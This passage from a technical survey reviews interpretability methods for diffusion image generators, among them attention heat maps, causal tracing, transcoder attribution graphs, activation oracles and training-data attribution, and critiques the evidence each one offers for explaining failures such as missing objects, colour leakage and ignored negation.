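DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps) collects the weight that each image position gives to one word, in every layer, every denoising step and every head (one of the parallel copies of attention within a layer). Some layers work on coarser grids than others, so DAAM enlarges each grid to the size of the image and then adds them all up:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,i,h} \tilde F_{t,i,h,k}[x,y]$$

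Here $\tilde F$ is the enlarged weight for word $k$ at position $(x,y)$, at step $t$, layer $i$ and head $h$. To turn the heat map into a mask, DAAM keeps the positions where $D_k$ is at least a chosen fraction $\tau$ of its maximum.

This example uses invented weights for "tiger" in an image with four positions. The coarse layer has one position, so its value applies to all four.

| Position | Fine layer, early step | Fine layer, late step | Coarse layer | Total |
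|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Top right | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Bottom left | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With $\tau = 0.4$ the cut-off is 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56, so the mask covers the top half. Because the cut-off depends only on the word's own maximum, even a comma with very little attention anywhere gets a mask.

To validate DAAM, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with the nouns swapped, then outlined the objects by hand. They compared DAAM's masks with the hand-drawn ones by intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. For common objects, DAAM averaged 64.8 out of 100 on the ordinary captions and 60.8 on the swapped ones. A mask covering the whole image scored about 20. People also rated the maps for other kinds of word.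 On average, they rated maps for verbs and adjectives about "good" and maps for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

So the map for "monkey" usually covers the monkey. But a high score on this test shows only that a method can locate an object, and doesn't establish what caused the object to appear. Mask2Former, a segmentation model, scored 84.0 and 80.0 on the same objects even though it had no part in making the pictures.

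The team then used the maps to study prompts that name two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", which often produced only one of them. Across 1,000 prompts, 52% of images were correct when the two things belonged to the same category, compared with 61% when they didn't. The two words' maps also overlapped more for similar things, with an intersection over union (IoU) of 46.7 compared with 22.9. More than 70% of images contained both things when the overlap was low, compared with at most 36% when it was high.

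The overlap could also be a result of the failure, because once the model has drawn only a zebra, the zebra is the best match for the word "giraffe". DeLeaker provides better evidence that attention contributes to the failure, since it reduced leakage between similar animals by changing the attention.

### Maps for words outside the prompt

DAAM can't make a map for the unrequested rider, because the prompt "a horse" has no word for one. Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, removed this restriction. They save the image's queries $Q$ during generation, encode a second text called the attribution prompt, and match its keys $K'$ against those queries:

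$$D_k(X') = \sum_{i,t,h} \text{resize}\left(A_{h,k}(Q_{i,t}, K'_i)\right)$$

$X'$ is the encoded attribution prompt and $A$ the resulting attention weights. For a picture made from "monkey with hat walking", the attribution prompt "mouth" highlights the monkey's mouth. If the attribution prompt is identical to the prompt used to make the picture, the result is DAAM's map.

A map for "rider" would show where the rider is, but not that the word put the rider there, since the generator never received that word. The map also depends heavily on how one describes the object. Replacing class names with vectors learned from one labelled picture per class raised the IoU of the best segmentation method from 52.1 to 86.6, although those vectors had no role in generating the images.

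In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025) used these maps to study social bias. They generated 100 faces for each of 20 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, mapped the occupation and the word "gender" or "race" in every image, and kept the top 30% of pixels in each map as a mask. They treated the overlap between the two masks as a measure of how far the model entangles the two concepts. They also developed a correction that reduces the overlap during generation, and compared it with FairDiffusion, which balances the images by alternating genders in the prompt.

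| Method | Gap between shares of men and women | Overlap of occupation and gender (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| BiasMap's correction | 0.48 | 0.215 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.189 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that bias persists inside the model even when its output is balanced. The overlap between the two words' heat maps is at least as likely to measure something other than bias. Two unrelated masks that each cover 30% of the image would have an IoU of about 0.18 (0.09/0.51) by chance. The prompts also ask for "the face of" a person, so both words would be expected to match the face. In the unchanged model, journalists were almost evenly split between men and women and had an overlap of 0.434, while mechanics were nearly all of one gender and had an overlap of only 0.175. Across the 20 occupations, the correlation between the gender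 gap and the overlap, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.3. If overlap tracked stereotyping, one would expect a positive correlation.

### Reading failures from the shape of a map

Several researchers have used maps to predict failures before the image is finished. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, trained a small network to read the attention maps at step 5 of 25 and predict the finished image's ImageReward, an automatic score for human preference. They also describe how the maps look in different kinds of failure:

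- If an object is missing or has the wrong attribute, the map for the relevant word is diffuse.
- If there are too few copies of an object, attention collapses onto one region.
- If there are too many, the map breaks up into several weak spots.

On FLUX, predictions made at step 5 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the final scores, and those made at step 10 had a correlation of 0.79. The researchers chose test images to cover a wide range of quality, which probably makes these figures higher than they would be in ordinary use.

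*Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" to mean the omission of requested objects. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all four requested objects only 27% of the time, but for 80% of prompts at least one of 11 seeds produced all four. The paper's detector abandons an unpromising image and starts again from another seed, which cut the time needed to get a complete image by up to 32%. The detector combines attention maps with the model's current prediction of the finished image, so the maps account for only part of this improvement.

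Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, measure how diffuse a map is by scaling its values $p_i$ to add up to one and calculating their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. The four totals for "tiger" in the table have an entropy of 1.26. An even spread across the four would give 1.39, and a map with everything in one position would give 0.

These signs work much better for detecting omissions than over-literal rendering. If a prompt compares a coach to a tiger, a compact "tiger" map early in generation suggests that the model will wrongly draw a tiger, while a diffuse one may mean that it is correctly leaving the tiger out. A detector trained on ordinary captions would tend to classify the first as a success and the second as an omission. Neither team changed the maps to see whether the image improved, so their evidence is also only correlational.

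### A style has no outline

A palette or manner of drawing covers the whole picture, so a heat map can't link it to one region. In *Attention of a Kiss*, Cole and Grierson (2025) made maps for the video model Wan with the prompt "A cinematic romantic kiss between two people". The map for "kiss" clustered around the lips and faces, while the one for "romantic" spread across the scene. This is the expected result, though the study was artistic and used two seeds per prompt.

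A broad map can correctly show that a word affects the whole image. Tang and colleagues found that "rusty" had a broad map in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". When they changed the word to "metallic" or "wooden", the shed became grey or wooden along with the shovel, so the adjective did affect the whole scene. But punctuation, articles and the names of objects the model fails to draw also have broad maps. Someone looking for the source of an unwanted style would therefore find several broad maps and have no way to rank them.

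Some styles may not show up in the maps. For example, a style that reaches FLUX.1 through CLIP's whole-prompt vector would bypass the attention to words. GPT-4o's yellow tint apparently occurred with every prompt, so even if outsiders could inspect the model, they might find no word linked to it.

### Where a word was read and what it supplied

The shed experiment also exposes a deeper problem with DAAM, which ignores the value vectors that carry information from a word to a position in the image. To keep the layout the same, Tang and colleagues fixed all the attention weights between image and text at their values for "rusty". The three pictures therefore had identical maps but showed different materials, so the difference must have come through the value vectors.

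*ETC* (2026), a paper on models that read images and answer in text, gives the relevant algebra. If one removes token $i$ and holds all the other weights fixed, the output of attention changes by

$$o - o^{(-i)} = A_i v_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the token's weight and $v_i$ its value vector. A token with a weight of 0.09 and a value vector of length 10 changes the output by 0.9. One with a weight of 0.42 and a vector of length 1 changes it by only 0.42, although its map would be far brighter.

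*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) defends these maps by arguing that attention weights control how much of each token's information gets through, so they should help predict the effect of removing that token. That is reasonable when the value vectors have similar lengths. But the argument covers only how much a token contributes, and an investigator usually wants to know what it contributes.

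Choosing among the heads can recover some of the content. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a prompt for a mouse and other office objects on a desk, and it drew both the animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. A map from the 30 heads (out of 128) that respond most to animal words covered only the animal, and one from the 30 that respond most to electronics covered only the computer mouse. These maps explain the double image better than DAAM's does, though this is a single example. In a test on 100 pictures of animals, choosing heads raised the IoU only from 0.754 to 0.777.

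For newer transformer backbones, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, replaced the weights with the outputs of attention, which already include the value vectors. They pass extra tokens for concepts such as "dragon" and "sky" through FLUX.1-schnell. These tokens take in information from the image patches and from each other, but the patches and the prompt ignore them, so the picture stays the same. If $o_x$ stands for the patches' outputs and $o_c$ for the concepts' outputs, the map for one layer is

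$$\phi(o_x, o_c) = \text{softmax}(o_x o_c^T).$$

The team tested the maps by segmenting photographs.

| Method | IoU, one main object | IoU, several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention on FLUX | 71.0 | 51.4 |
| DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| FLUX's attention weights | 59.9 | 27.0 |

The maps are clearly sharper, especially in crowded scenes. But the team made them from real photographs, which it partly covered in noise and passed through FLUX. The method can find a dog in a picture that no prompt produced, and by design its concept tokens can't influence the image. A sharp map for "tiger" is therefore good evidence that the model represents a tiger there, but it isn't evidence of which part of the prompt led to it.

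### Credit on the wrong token

A map assigns a region to a token, but the token's vector may contain the meaning of other words. Kaplan and colleagues found that in "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" comes to represent a pool table. If the picture shows one, the map for "pool" would probably cover it, but wouldn't show that "table" had changed the meaning of "pool". The vector for "Gate" alone can contain the meaning of "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", so a weak map for "Bridge" wouldn't mean that the word was unimportant.

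Such mixing is the exception in ordinary prompts, but it was behind most of the wrong senses in Kaplan and colleagues' collection of failures.

Heat maps can also link parts of the image to tokens that aren't words. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues use the marker that opens the prompt to represent the background, because it attracts attention there. When Chen and colleagues masked every word in their two-animal prompts, the model still usually produced an animal. *Padding Tone* (2025) describes a way to check whether padding contributes to the image, which is to generate it with the prompt's own padding but with the word vectors replaced by padding encoded without the prompt. Any part of the prompt that still appears must have come through the prompt's own padding.

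*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) averages a token's vector over many sentences where it occurs in the same position. The average keeps the word and its position but loses most of the context of any one sentence, so it could be used to test for mixing between words. If "a pool by a table" stopped producing pool tables when the model received averaged vectors, mixing would be the likely cause.

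### Attention and effect

Even a token with the right meaning and a bright heat map may have little effect on the image. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied prompts such as one that places a red square below a blue circle. Removing one head's attention to the words for the spatial relation reduced accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads made almost no difference. DAAM adds up all the heads equally, so a decisive head contributes no more to the map than an irrelevant one with the same attention weights.

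Huang and colleagues found that an object that is merely mentioned gets nearly as much attention as one that is requested, so the maps for a wanted and an unwanted tiger could look much alike. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may take such maps as proof of cause, and they told participants in their small study that the panels only summarise attention.

Heat maps are more useful for deciding what to change than for showing what caused an error. In DeLeaker, for example, the maps identify which regions to intervene on, and the evidence about cause comes from the results of the intervention.

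## Tracing a failure through the network's components

A heat map can show where in a picture the model used the word "tiger", but not what the network then did with it. To find out, researchers change activations inside the network and generate the picture again.

### Corrupting a word and restoring one layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted a method called causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion. For a prompt that asks for the style of Van Gogh, it works like this:

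1. Generate the picture normally and store every layer's activations.
2. Add random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh" and generate again, so that the style disappears.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but put one layer's stored activations back at every denoising step.

If the style returns, that layer's activations are enough to produce it. The team used CLIPScore to measure the recovery.

The backbone was a U-Net, the design that came before today's transformers. Its cross-attention layers pass information from the prompt to image patches, and its self-attention layers pass information between patches. Several layers could restore each property, and these layers differed between properties. The U-Net's first self-attention layer, for example, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the CLIP text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the corrupted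 phrase, restored every property.

This simple result for the text encoder didn't carry over to other models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no such place in Stable Diffusion XL, which has two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They therefore changed the prompt at the cross-attention layers instead, giving a few neighbouring layers a version without the artist's name while the rest received the original. In Stable Diffusion XL, changing the prompt for three of the 70 cross-attention layers removed an artist's style, and changing it for five others removed an object.

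The earlier study found cross-attention layers mostly unimportant, but the two results can both be right, because a layer may be necessary for a style without being able to restore it alone. In DeepFloyd, the important layers also depended on the prompt. The layers that determined who appeared as the British monarch began at layer 6, while those for the US president began at layer 12. So even within one model, finding the layers behind one failure may not help much in finding those behind another.

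Both methods start from a word in the prompt that the investigator can corrupt or replace, so neither can trace why a model puts a rider on a horse when the prompt doesn't mention a rider.

### Choices the prompt leaves open

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where such unprompted choices appear. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts like "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label the gender, age or race of the person in each finished picture. They trained linear probes to predict those labels from each layer's activations. The probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and most accurate near the middle of the network.

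The researchers suggest that the choice comes from the initial noise. One patch may contain a hint of lipstick and another a hint of a hairstyle, and self-attention spreads these cues until the whole picture is consistent. But a probe only shows where the choice is detectable, and it could have arisen earlier.

The team therefore also tried to change the choice. They added a probe's learned direction to the activations of a few layers, steering each batch of images towards a randomly chosen group. The table shows how far the mix of people was from even, where 0 is perfectly balanced.

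| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Retraining cross-attention layers | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Retraining self-attention layers | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

For gender, 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 to about 56 to 44. Steering clearly works better after self-attention, but retraining worked better on cross-attention layers for age and race. The researchers call self-attention the true locus of these choices, which goes further than this mixed evidence supports.

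Details that the prompt leaves unstated can also come from the word vectors rather than the noise. The vector for "doctor" may already carry an association with men, which cross-attention would bring into the picture. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 with pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race, using the same seed for both. They then copied one layer's image activations from the first run into the second during the early denoising steps, and measured how much this brought the second picture closer to the first. In FLUX.1-dev, layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 had the largest effects.

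However, these prompts named the gender or race, so the experiment traces how the model follows a request. The model may use different layers when it makes that choice unprompted. To test for such a difference, Zaleska's team trained probes to distinguish men the model had drawn by default from men the prompt had requested. Across eight such comparisons, accuracy ranged from 57% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The team concludes that the mechanisms differ, but the probes may only have detected traces of the extra word in the prompt.

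None of these studies looked for a rider. Researchers could do so with the same procedure, by sorting images generated from the prompt "a horse" into those with and without a rider and probing each layer for the difference between the two groups.

### From activations to features

A layer is a large unit. Knowing that layer 18 matters doesn't tell an investigator which of the many things it represents was responsible. One way to break its activations down is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a combination of a few recognisable features:

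$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list $z$ is much longer than $a$, but nearly all its entries are zero for any one input because training penalises large activations. Training also pushes the reconstruction $\hat a$ towards $a$. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature. People work out what a feature represents by looking at the image patches or words that activate it most. For a patch on a fire engine, the active features might represent red, metal and a straight edge.

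This shows which features are present at one point in the network, but not how one leads to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) lie between them and transform the vector at each position separately and nonlinearly. A transcoder helps trace the connection by predicting an MLP's output from its input, again through a few active features. Each feature then has one direction that activates it and another that it adds to the output, so a researcher can calculate its effect on a later feature.

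Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for FLUX.1-schnell. The model's first 19 blocks are double-stream, with separate MLPs for image patches and text tokens. The other 38 are single-stream and process both together. The team trained 32 transcoders to cover the first 16 blocks, each with 49,152 features for vectors of 3,072 numbers. At the three depths compared, transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs about as well as, or slightly better than, sparse autoencoders with a similar number of active features.

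The transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs exactly. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs, the pictures kept their composition and general style but differed in textures and small objects.

### How DifFRACT splits one feature's input

DifFRACT, the team's tracing method, starts from one target feature, such as one that responds to red in a particular image patch. The model runs once on the prompt, and the method stores what happened at one denoising step. It then builds a simplified copy of the network for that step:

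- A transcoder replaces each MLP, and the method adds back the transcoder's error on this input, so the output stays the same.
- The attention weights stay fixed at the values they had in the original run.
- The divisor that each normalisation layer uses to rescale its input also stays fixed.

As long as the same features remain active, everything left between them is linear. The target's input $h^*$, the number that goes into its ReLU, is therefore a constant plus a sum of separate contributions:

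$$h^* = b^* + \sum_s A_s, \qquad A_s = z_s\,v_s \text{ for a feature.}$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, and $v_s$ is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target. The remaining contributions come from the prompt's vectors, the noisy latent and the transcoders' errors.

Suppose the prompt is "a white stop sign" and the target is the red feature. The numbers are invented.

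| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for red objects, active on "stop sign" | 5 | +4 | +20 |
| Feature for white, active on "white" | 6 | −2 | −12 |
| Noisy latent | | | +3 |
| Transcoder errors | | | +2 |
| Constant | | | −1 |

The total is 12, so the red feature is active even though the prompt specified white. Without the contribution from "stop sign", the total would be −8 and the feature would be inactive.

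The method then repeats the calculation for the most influential sources, then for their sources, up to 1,000 times. The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features fed into which. The graph for a feature of the image typically starts with about 10,000 points. Merging those that differ only in position and dropping the weak ones leaves about 310.

The split is exact before the method drops anything, but it doesn't fully explain the target's input. In the final graphs for image features, recognisable or at least nameable features account for only 46% of that input on average, errors for 30% and the model's raw inputs for 12%. For text features, the share explained by features is 84%.

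To check the graphs against the real model, Mazur and colleagues switched off single features in the unmodified network and measured how much other features changed. The predicted and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.68 in graphs for image features and 0.55 in those for text features. These correlations are fairly good, but a particular link could still easily be wrong.

The graphs also show when the words influence the picture. On average, text sources supplied 89.9% of the total attribution at the first of the model's four denoising steps and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two. The early steps are therefore the place to look when tracing an unwanted object back to a word, even if the object becomes visible only later.

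### Overriding a default colour

FLUX.1-schnell often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one, and it also uses the usual colour when asked for a black ladybird or a blue pomegranate. GRADE traced similar default attributes to captions, but here the model draws the default despite an explicit request for something else.

In the graph for the red feature, Mazur and colleagues found that features associated with red objects on the words "stop sign" pushed towards red, while features for the requested colour pushed against it. When they suppressed the red feature and three of the text features associated with red objects, 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each of the three prompts showed the requested colour. Suppressing the red feature alone fixed only a minority of the pictures.

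Suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one regardless of which three are added. The team therefore compared several ways of choosing the three additional features, using eight prompts and 30 seeds. One annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

| How the team chose the three companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
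| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| No companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most different from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with red | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Using the graph worked only slightly better than using features that tend to be active together with red, and for the requested colour the difference isn't statistically significant. Using the graph also destroyed fewer objects, but that gap shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5 when a vision-language model relabelled the pictures. Nearly all the objects destroyed when using the graph came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, which failed on all 30 seeds. The team suggests that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable to the model.

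The graph's advantage was clearer on two other models. The figures below cover only pictures that were red without an intervention, and the vision-language model judged them all.

| Model | Requested colour: graph | Requested colour: active together | Destroyed: graph | Destroyed: active together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 79.3% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
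| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

So the graphs contain useful information about causes, not only about which features appear together. But the team "suppressed" each feature by multiplying its activation by −80, which reverses its effect and makes it 80 times as strong. A change that large could turn a stop sign white even if the feature had played only a small part in making it red. Multiplying by zero would be a better test of the feature's original role, because it only removes the feature's contribution.

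### Two senses, a style, a leak and a missing "no"

Ambiguous words were one of the clearer cases. For the prompt "a bat", FLUX.1-schnell drew the animal on all five seeds, but the graph also contained active features for baseball. When Mazur and colleagues amplified five of these features 30-fold, 33% of pictures showed a baseball reading, in some cases with the wooden bat beside the animal, and at 100-fold the share was 70%. This fits White and Cotterell's idea that both senses remain available inside the model. It also shows that a second sense can be present in the model without appearing in the picture.

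For style, the team traced a feature that responds to watercolour in any subject. Its graph contained no features for the object in the picture. The main sources included image features for steam and bright mixed colours, and text features for haze and pastel shades. Turning five such components up or down together strengthened or weakened the watercolour look and left the cat in the picture unchanged. Like Conceptor, this method breaks a style into simpler parts, but it also locates each part in the backbone. However, the prompt had asked for watercolour, and the team presents the case as an illustration, without a blind test. Tracing a style that nobody requested would be more informative here.

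The leakage experiment used prompts such as "a red apple and a blue cup". The graph for the blue feature contained weak contributions from red text features, 10 to 100 times smaller than the main ones. When the researchers amplified those red features 30-fold, the blue object turned red in 25% of 80 pictures, and the surroundings turned red instead in 62.5%.

The researchers showed that strengthening red features can produce red in the wrong place, which is unsurprising. They say that the causal direction is clear, but this result doesn't show that the features cause ordinary leakage. To test that, one would collect pictures in which the cup had turned red without intervention, switch the features off, and check whether the cup became blue. The effect also varied with the seed, because on some seeds the red features weren't in the graph at all.

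For negation, the team used prompts such as "a room without a cat". They found a text feature that was active on "without" and on words like "empty", which suggests that the text side of the network had registered the absence. Here is how often the cat stayed out of the picture across 16 such prompts and five seeds:

| Intervention | No cat |
|---|---|
| None | 8.75% |
| Features for emptiness amplified 30-fold | 12.5% |
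| Features for "cat" suppressed | 100% |

The team concludes that the information about absence forms correctly but doesn't pass from text to image. This agrees with the probe results of Huang and colleagues, and with their finding that dropping the word worked much better than excluding the object explicitly. But the only evidence that the information doesn't pass is that one set of features had little effect, and other features may carry the negation. Suppressing the features for "cat" would presumably also remove a cat that the user wanted.

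In a related case, the model draws round wheels when asked for a bicycle with square ones, and none of the interventions fixed this. Suppressing a text feature for roundness had no effect. Amplifying image features for angular shapes added square outlines around the wheels, but the wheels stayed round.

Three annotators labelled the ambiguity experiment, and each label was decided by majority vote. The leakage and negation results each come from a single annotator. Using the vision-language model's labels considerably changed some of the rates in the ten blind experiments but did not reverse any comparison.

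### Asking the activations questions

DifFRACT requires someone to find and name the right feature first. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a question-answering model for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, that lets the investigator ask questions in ordinary language instead. Such models are called activation oracles.

A small network compresses the activations of all the image patches into 64 vectors. These replace 64 tokens inside Llama 3.1 8B, which then answers questions such as "What colour is the door?". The team trained the oracle on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated pictures, with a separate version for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28.

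They tested the oracle on 1,000 new pictures, with 3,000 questions about details in the prompt and 3,000 about details the prompt had left open. They compared it with a slightly larger vision-language model that looked at the generator's current prediction of the finished picture. The oracle was more accurate than this model at every step and on both kinds of question, with an especially large lead at step 6. It did poorly when it received no activations or activations from a different picture, so it wasn't just guessing from the question. Its accuracy on details from the prompt stayed about level across the three steps, while its accuracy on the open details tended to rise as denoising went on.

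Asking the oracle "Is anyone riding the horse?" at each step, and noting when the answer changes, could help show when a hallucination begins. But the oracle may have learned that horses often have riders, so it could detect a horse and answer yes before anything in the activations represented a rider. A fair test would include images in which the horse ends up without a rider, and check whether the oracle's answers differ from those for images in which it has one.

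The team also worked backwards through the oracle to show that its answers depend on something the generator uses. They trained a small add-on to the generator so that the oracle's answer changed, for example from "photography" to "pencil", and did this for eight properties, including watercolour, sepia and rain. Each method had to stay within the same limit on how much the picture could change.

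| Method | Success, tight limit | Success, loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 40.6% | 81.2% |
| Concept Sliders, an existing steering method | 16.8% | 75.8% |
| Vision-language model in place of the oracle | 16.4% | 31.2% |

The oracle's advantage over Concept Sliders is large only when the picture has to stay close to the original. That case is more useful for finding causes, since a completely different picture provides little information about the original.

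### Ranking 1,375 components

The same backward calculation can rank parts of the generator. Yamamoto and colleagues generated pictures from pairs of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", using the same starting noise. They then gave each component $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}_c = (w_c^{\text{red}} - w_c^{\text{blue}}) \cdot \bar g_c.$$

The first factor is the difference between the component's outputs in the two runs. The second, $\bar g_c$, is the average sensitivity of the oracle's answer to that output. A component scores highly if its output differs between the runs in a direction that moves the answer from blue to red. The team scored 1,375 components, mostly attention heads and MLPs.

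The score is an approximation, so they tested it by replacing the outputs of the highest-ranked components with those from the other run at every denoising step. They then asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether the resulting picture had the other colour, style or subject.

| Components swapped | Chosen at random | Ranked with the vision-language model | Ranked with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
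| 8 | 8.7% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |

Swapping 32 components, about 2% of the total, was therefore usually enough to change the property. This is good evidence that the highly ranked components matter, but it's less clear that they matter for one property in particular. The MLPs in the first few blocks, especially the first, ranked highly for everything the team tested, and swapping components that every picture depends on tends to change many things at once. Lower down, the rankings did differ between render style, wetness and colour saturation.

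The prompts named all five properties in this test. A natural next case would be an unwanted object, such as the tiger a model might draw for "The coach is as fierce as a tiger". One could pair that prompt with "The coach is fierce", use the oracle to check whether the picture contains a tiger, and rank the components by their effect on the answer. Swapping the top few would then show whether the tiger disappears and whether the coach still looks fierce.

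The researchers say that the cost of training kept them from repeating the work with other seeds, model families or sizes. They also note that language models judged all the results, and that these judgments were not checked against human ones.

### From one feature to a failed picture

To use DifFRACT to find out why a picture shows the coach with a tiger's head, someone would first have to choose which of the roughly 1.6 million features in the 32 transcoders to trace. Mazur and colleagues describe their search as exploratory. They inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and looked at 50 to 100 points in each. They say they kept a graph when it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. That guards against reporting only successes, but the cases are still limited to those where a person happened to recognise the relevant features.

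Each graph explains one feature in one patch or token at one denoising step, and takes about 40 minutes to produce on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Tracing a single "tiger" feature in all 1,024 patches at all four steps would take about 114 days. In practice an investigator would pick a few patches and steps, and so would have to guess in advance where and when the failure began.

The cause may also lie in a part of the model that the graph leaves out. DifFRACT covers neither the last three double-stream blocks nor the 38 single-stream blocks. The team explains that the separate MLPs in double-stream blocks make it clear what counts as a path from text to image, and that it did not have enough computing power for 38 more transcoders. Chen and colleagues found four layers to be the most influential for gender and race in FLUX.1-dev, and three of them (18, 26 and 54) are outside the covered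 blocks.

The graph also can't trace the influence of CLIP's whole-prompt vector, because the simplified copy of the network treats the vector's effect on FLUX.1's blocks as constant. If a Chinese prompt produces a Chinese look through this vector, the graph can't attribute the look to it.

Freezing attention creates a similar problem. A graph can show that information passed from "tiger" to a patch on the coach's face, but not why "tiger" received so much attention weight there. That may be what one wants to know about an over-literal rendering. Mazur's team freezes attention, as is the practice in language-model research, and leaves the problem to future work.

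Combining methods could fill some of these gaps. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, point out that most existing tools are hard to combine because they work only at fixed layers, steps or modules. Their toolkit offers several kinds of intervention through one interface, but its published examples demonstrate steering and don't diagnose a failure.

None of these methods works on a closed model. Someone investigating a picture from GPT-Image-2 could look for the same failure in an open model, but they would need transcoders for that model. A full set for FLUX.1-schnell takes more than two days to train on one H100. The findings also might not apply to the closed model. When Mazur's team repeated the analysis of denoising steps, FLUX.1-dev closely matched FLUX.1-schnell, with image sources supplying about 94% of the attribution near the end. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium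 the figure was only 64%, so the prompt kept much more influence late in the process. If open models differ this much from one another, the cause of a failure in one is weak evidence about the cause of a similar failure in a closed model.

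## Tracing a failure to training images

Data attribution means identifying the training images whose absence from training would have changed a particular picture. Even a complete account of how FLUX.1 turned the word "tiger" into a tiger wouldn't show where the model had learned to do so. Nobody can retrain a model once for every set of images that might be left out, so researchers use methods that need less computation to estimate which images mattered, and retrain only to check the estimates.

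### Three kinds of estimate

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one training image from its gradient. The gradient is a list with one number per weight in the network, and it shows which small changes to the weights would increase the model's error (its loss) on that image. For a training image $z$ and a generated picture $\hat z$, the influence is

$$I(z, \hat z) = \nabla L(\hat z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

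The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. The product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ approximates how the weights would shift if $z$ were left out of training, and the remaining factor gives the effect of that shift on the loss for $\hat z$.

As an example, we can use a model with only two weights and leave out $H$. If the generated picture has the gradient (3, 1), a training image with the gradient (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, while one with (1, −3) scores 0. Real gradients are far too long to store for every training image, so methods such as TRAK and D-TRAK compress them with random projections, which loses some accuracy.

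Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, started from the generated picture instead. They changed the model to make it worse at reproducing that picture, with a penalty to preserve what it had learned about other images. They then ranked the training images by how much the model's loss on each had risen. The method needs one round of unlearning per generated picture, but the changed model must still process the whole training set. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) develops the approach further.

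Similarity search requires the least computation of the options. It compares vectors from an image encoder, such as CLIP or DINO (which was trained on images without captions), and returns the training images closest to the generated one. It doesn't use the generator, so it would return the same results for the same picture even if a different model had produced it.

### Turning a slow method into a search

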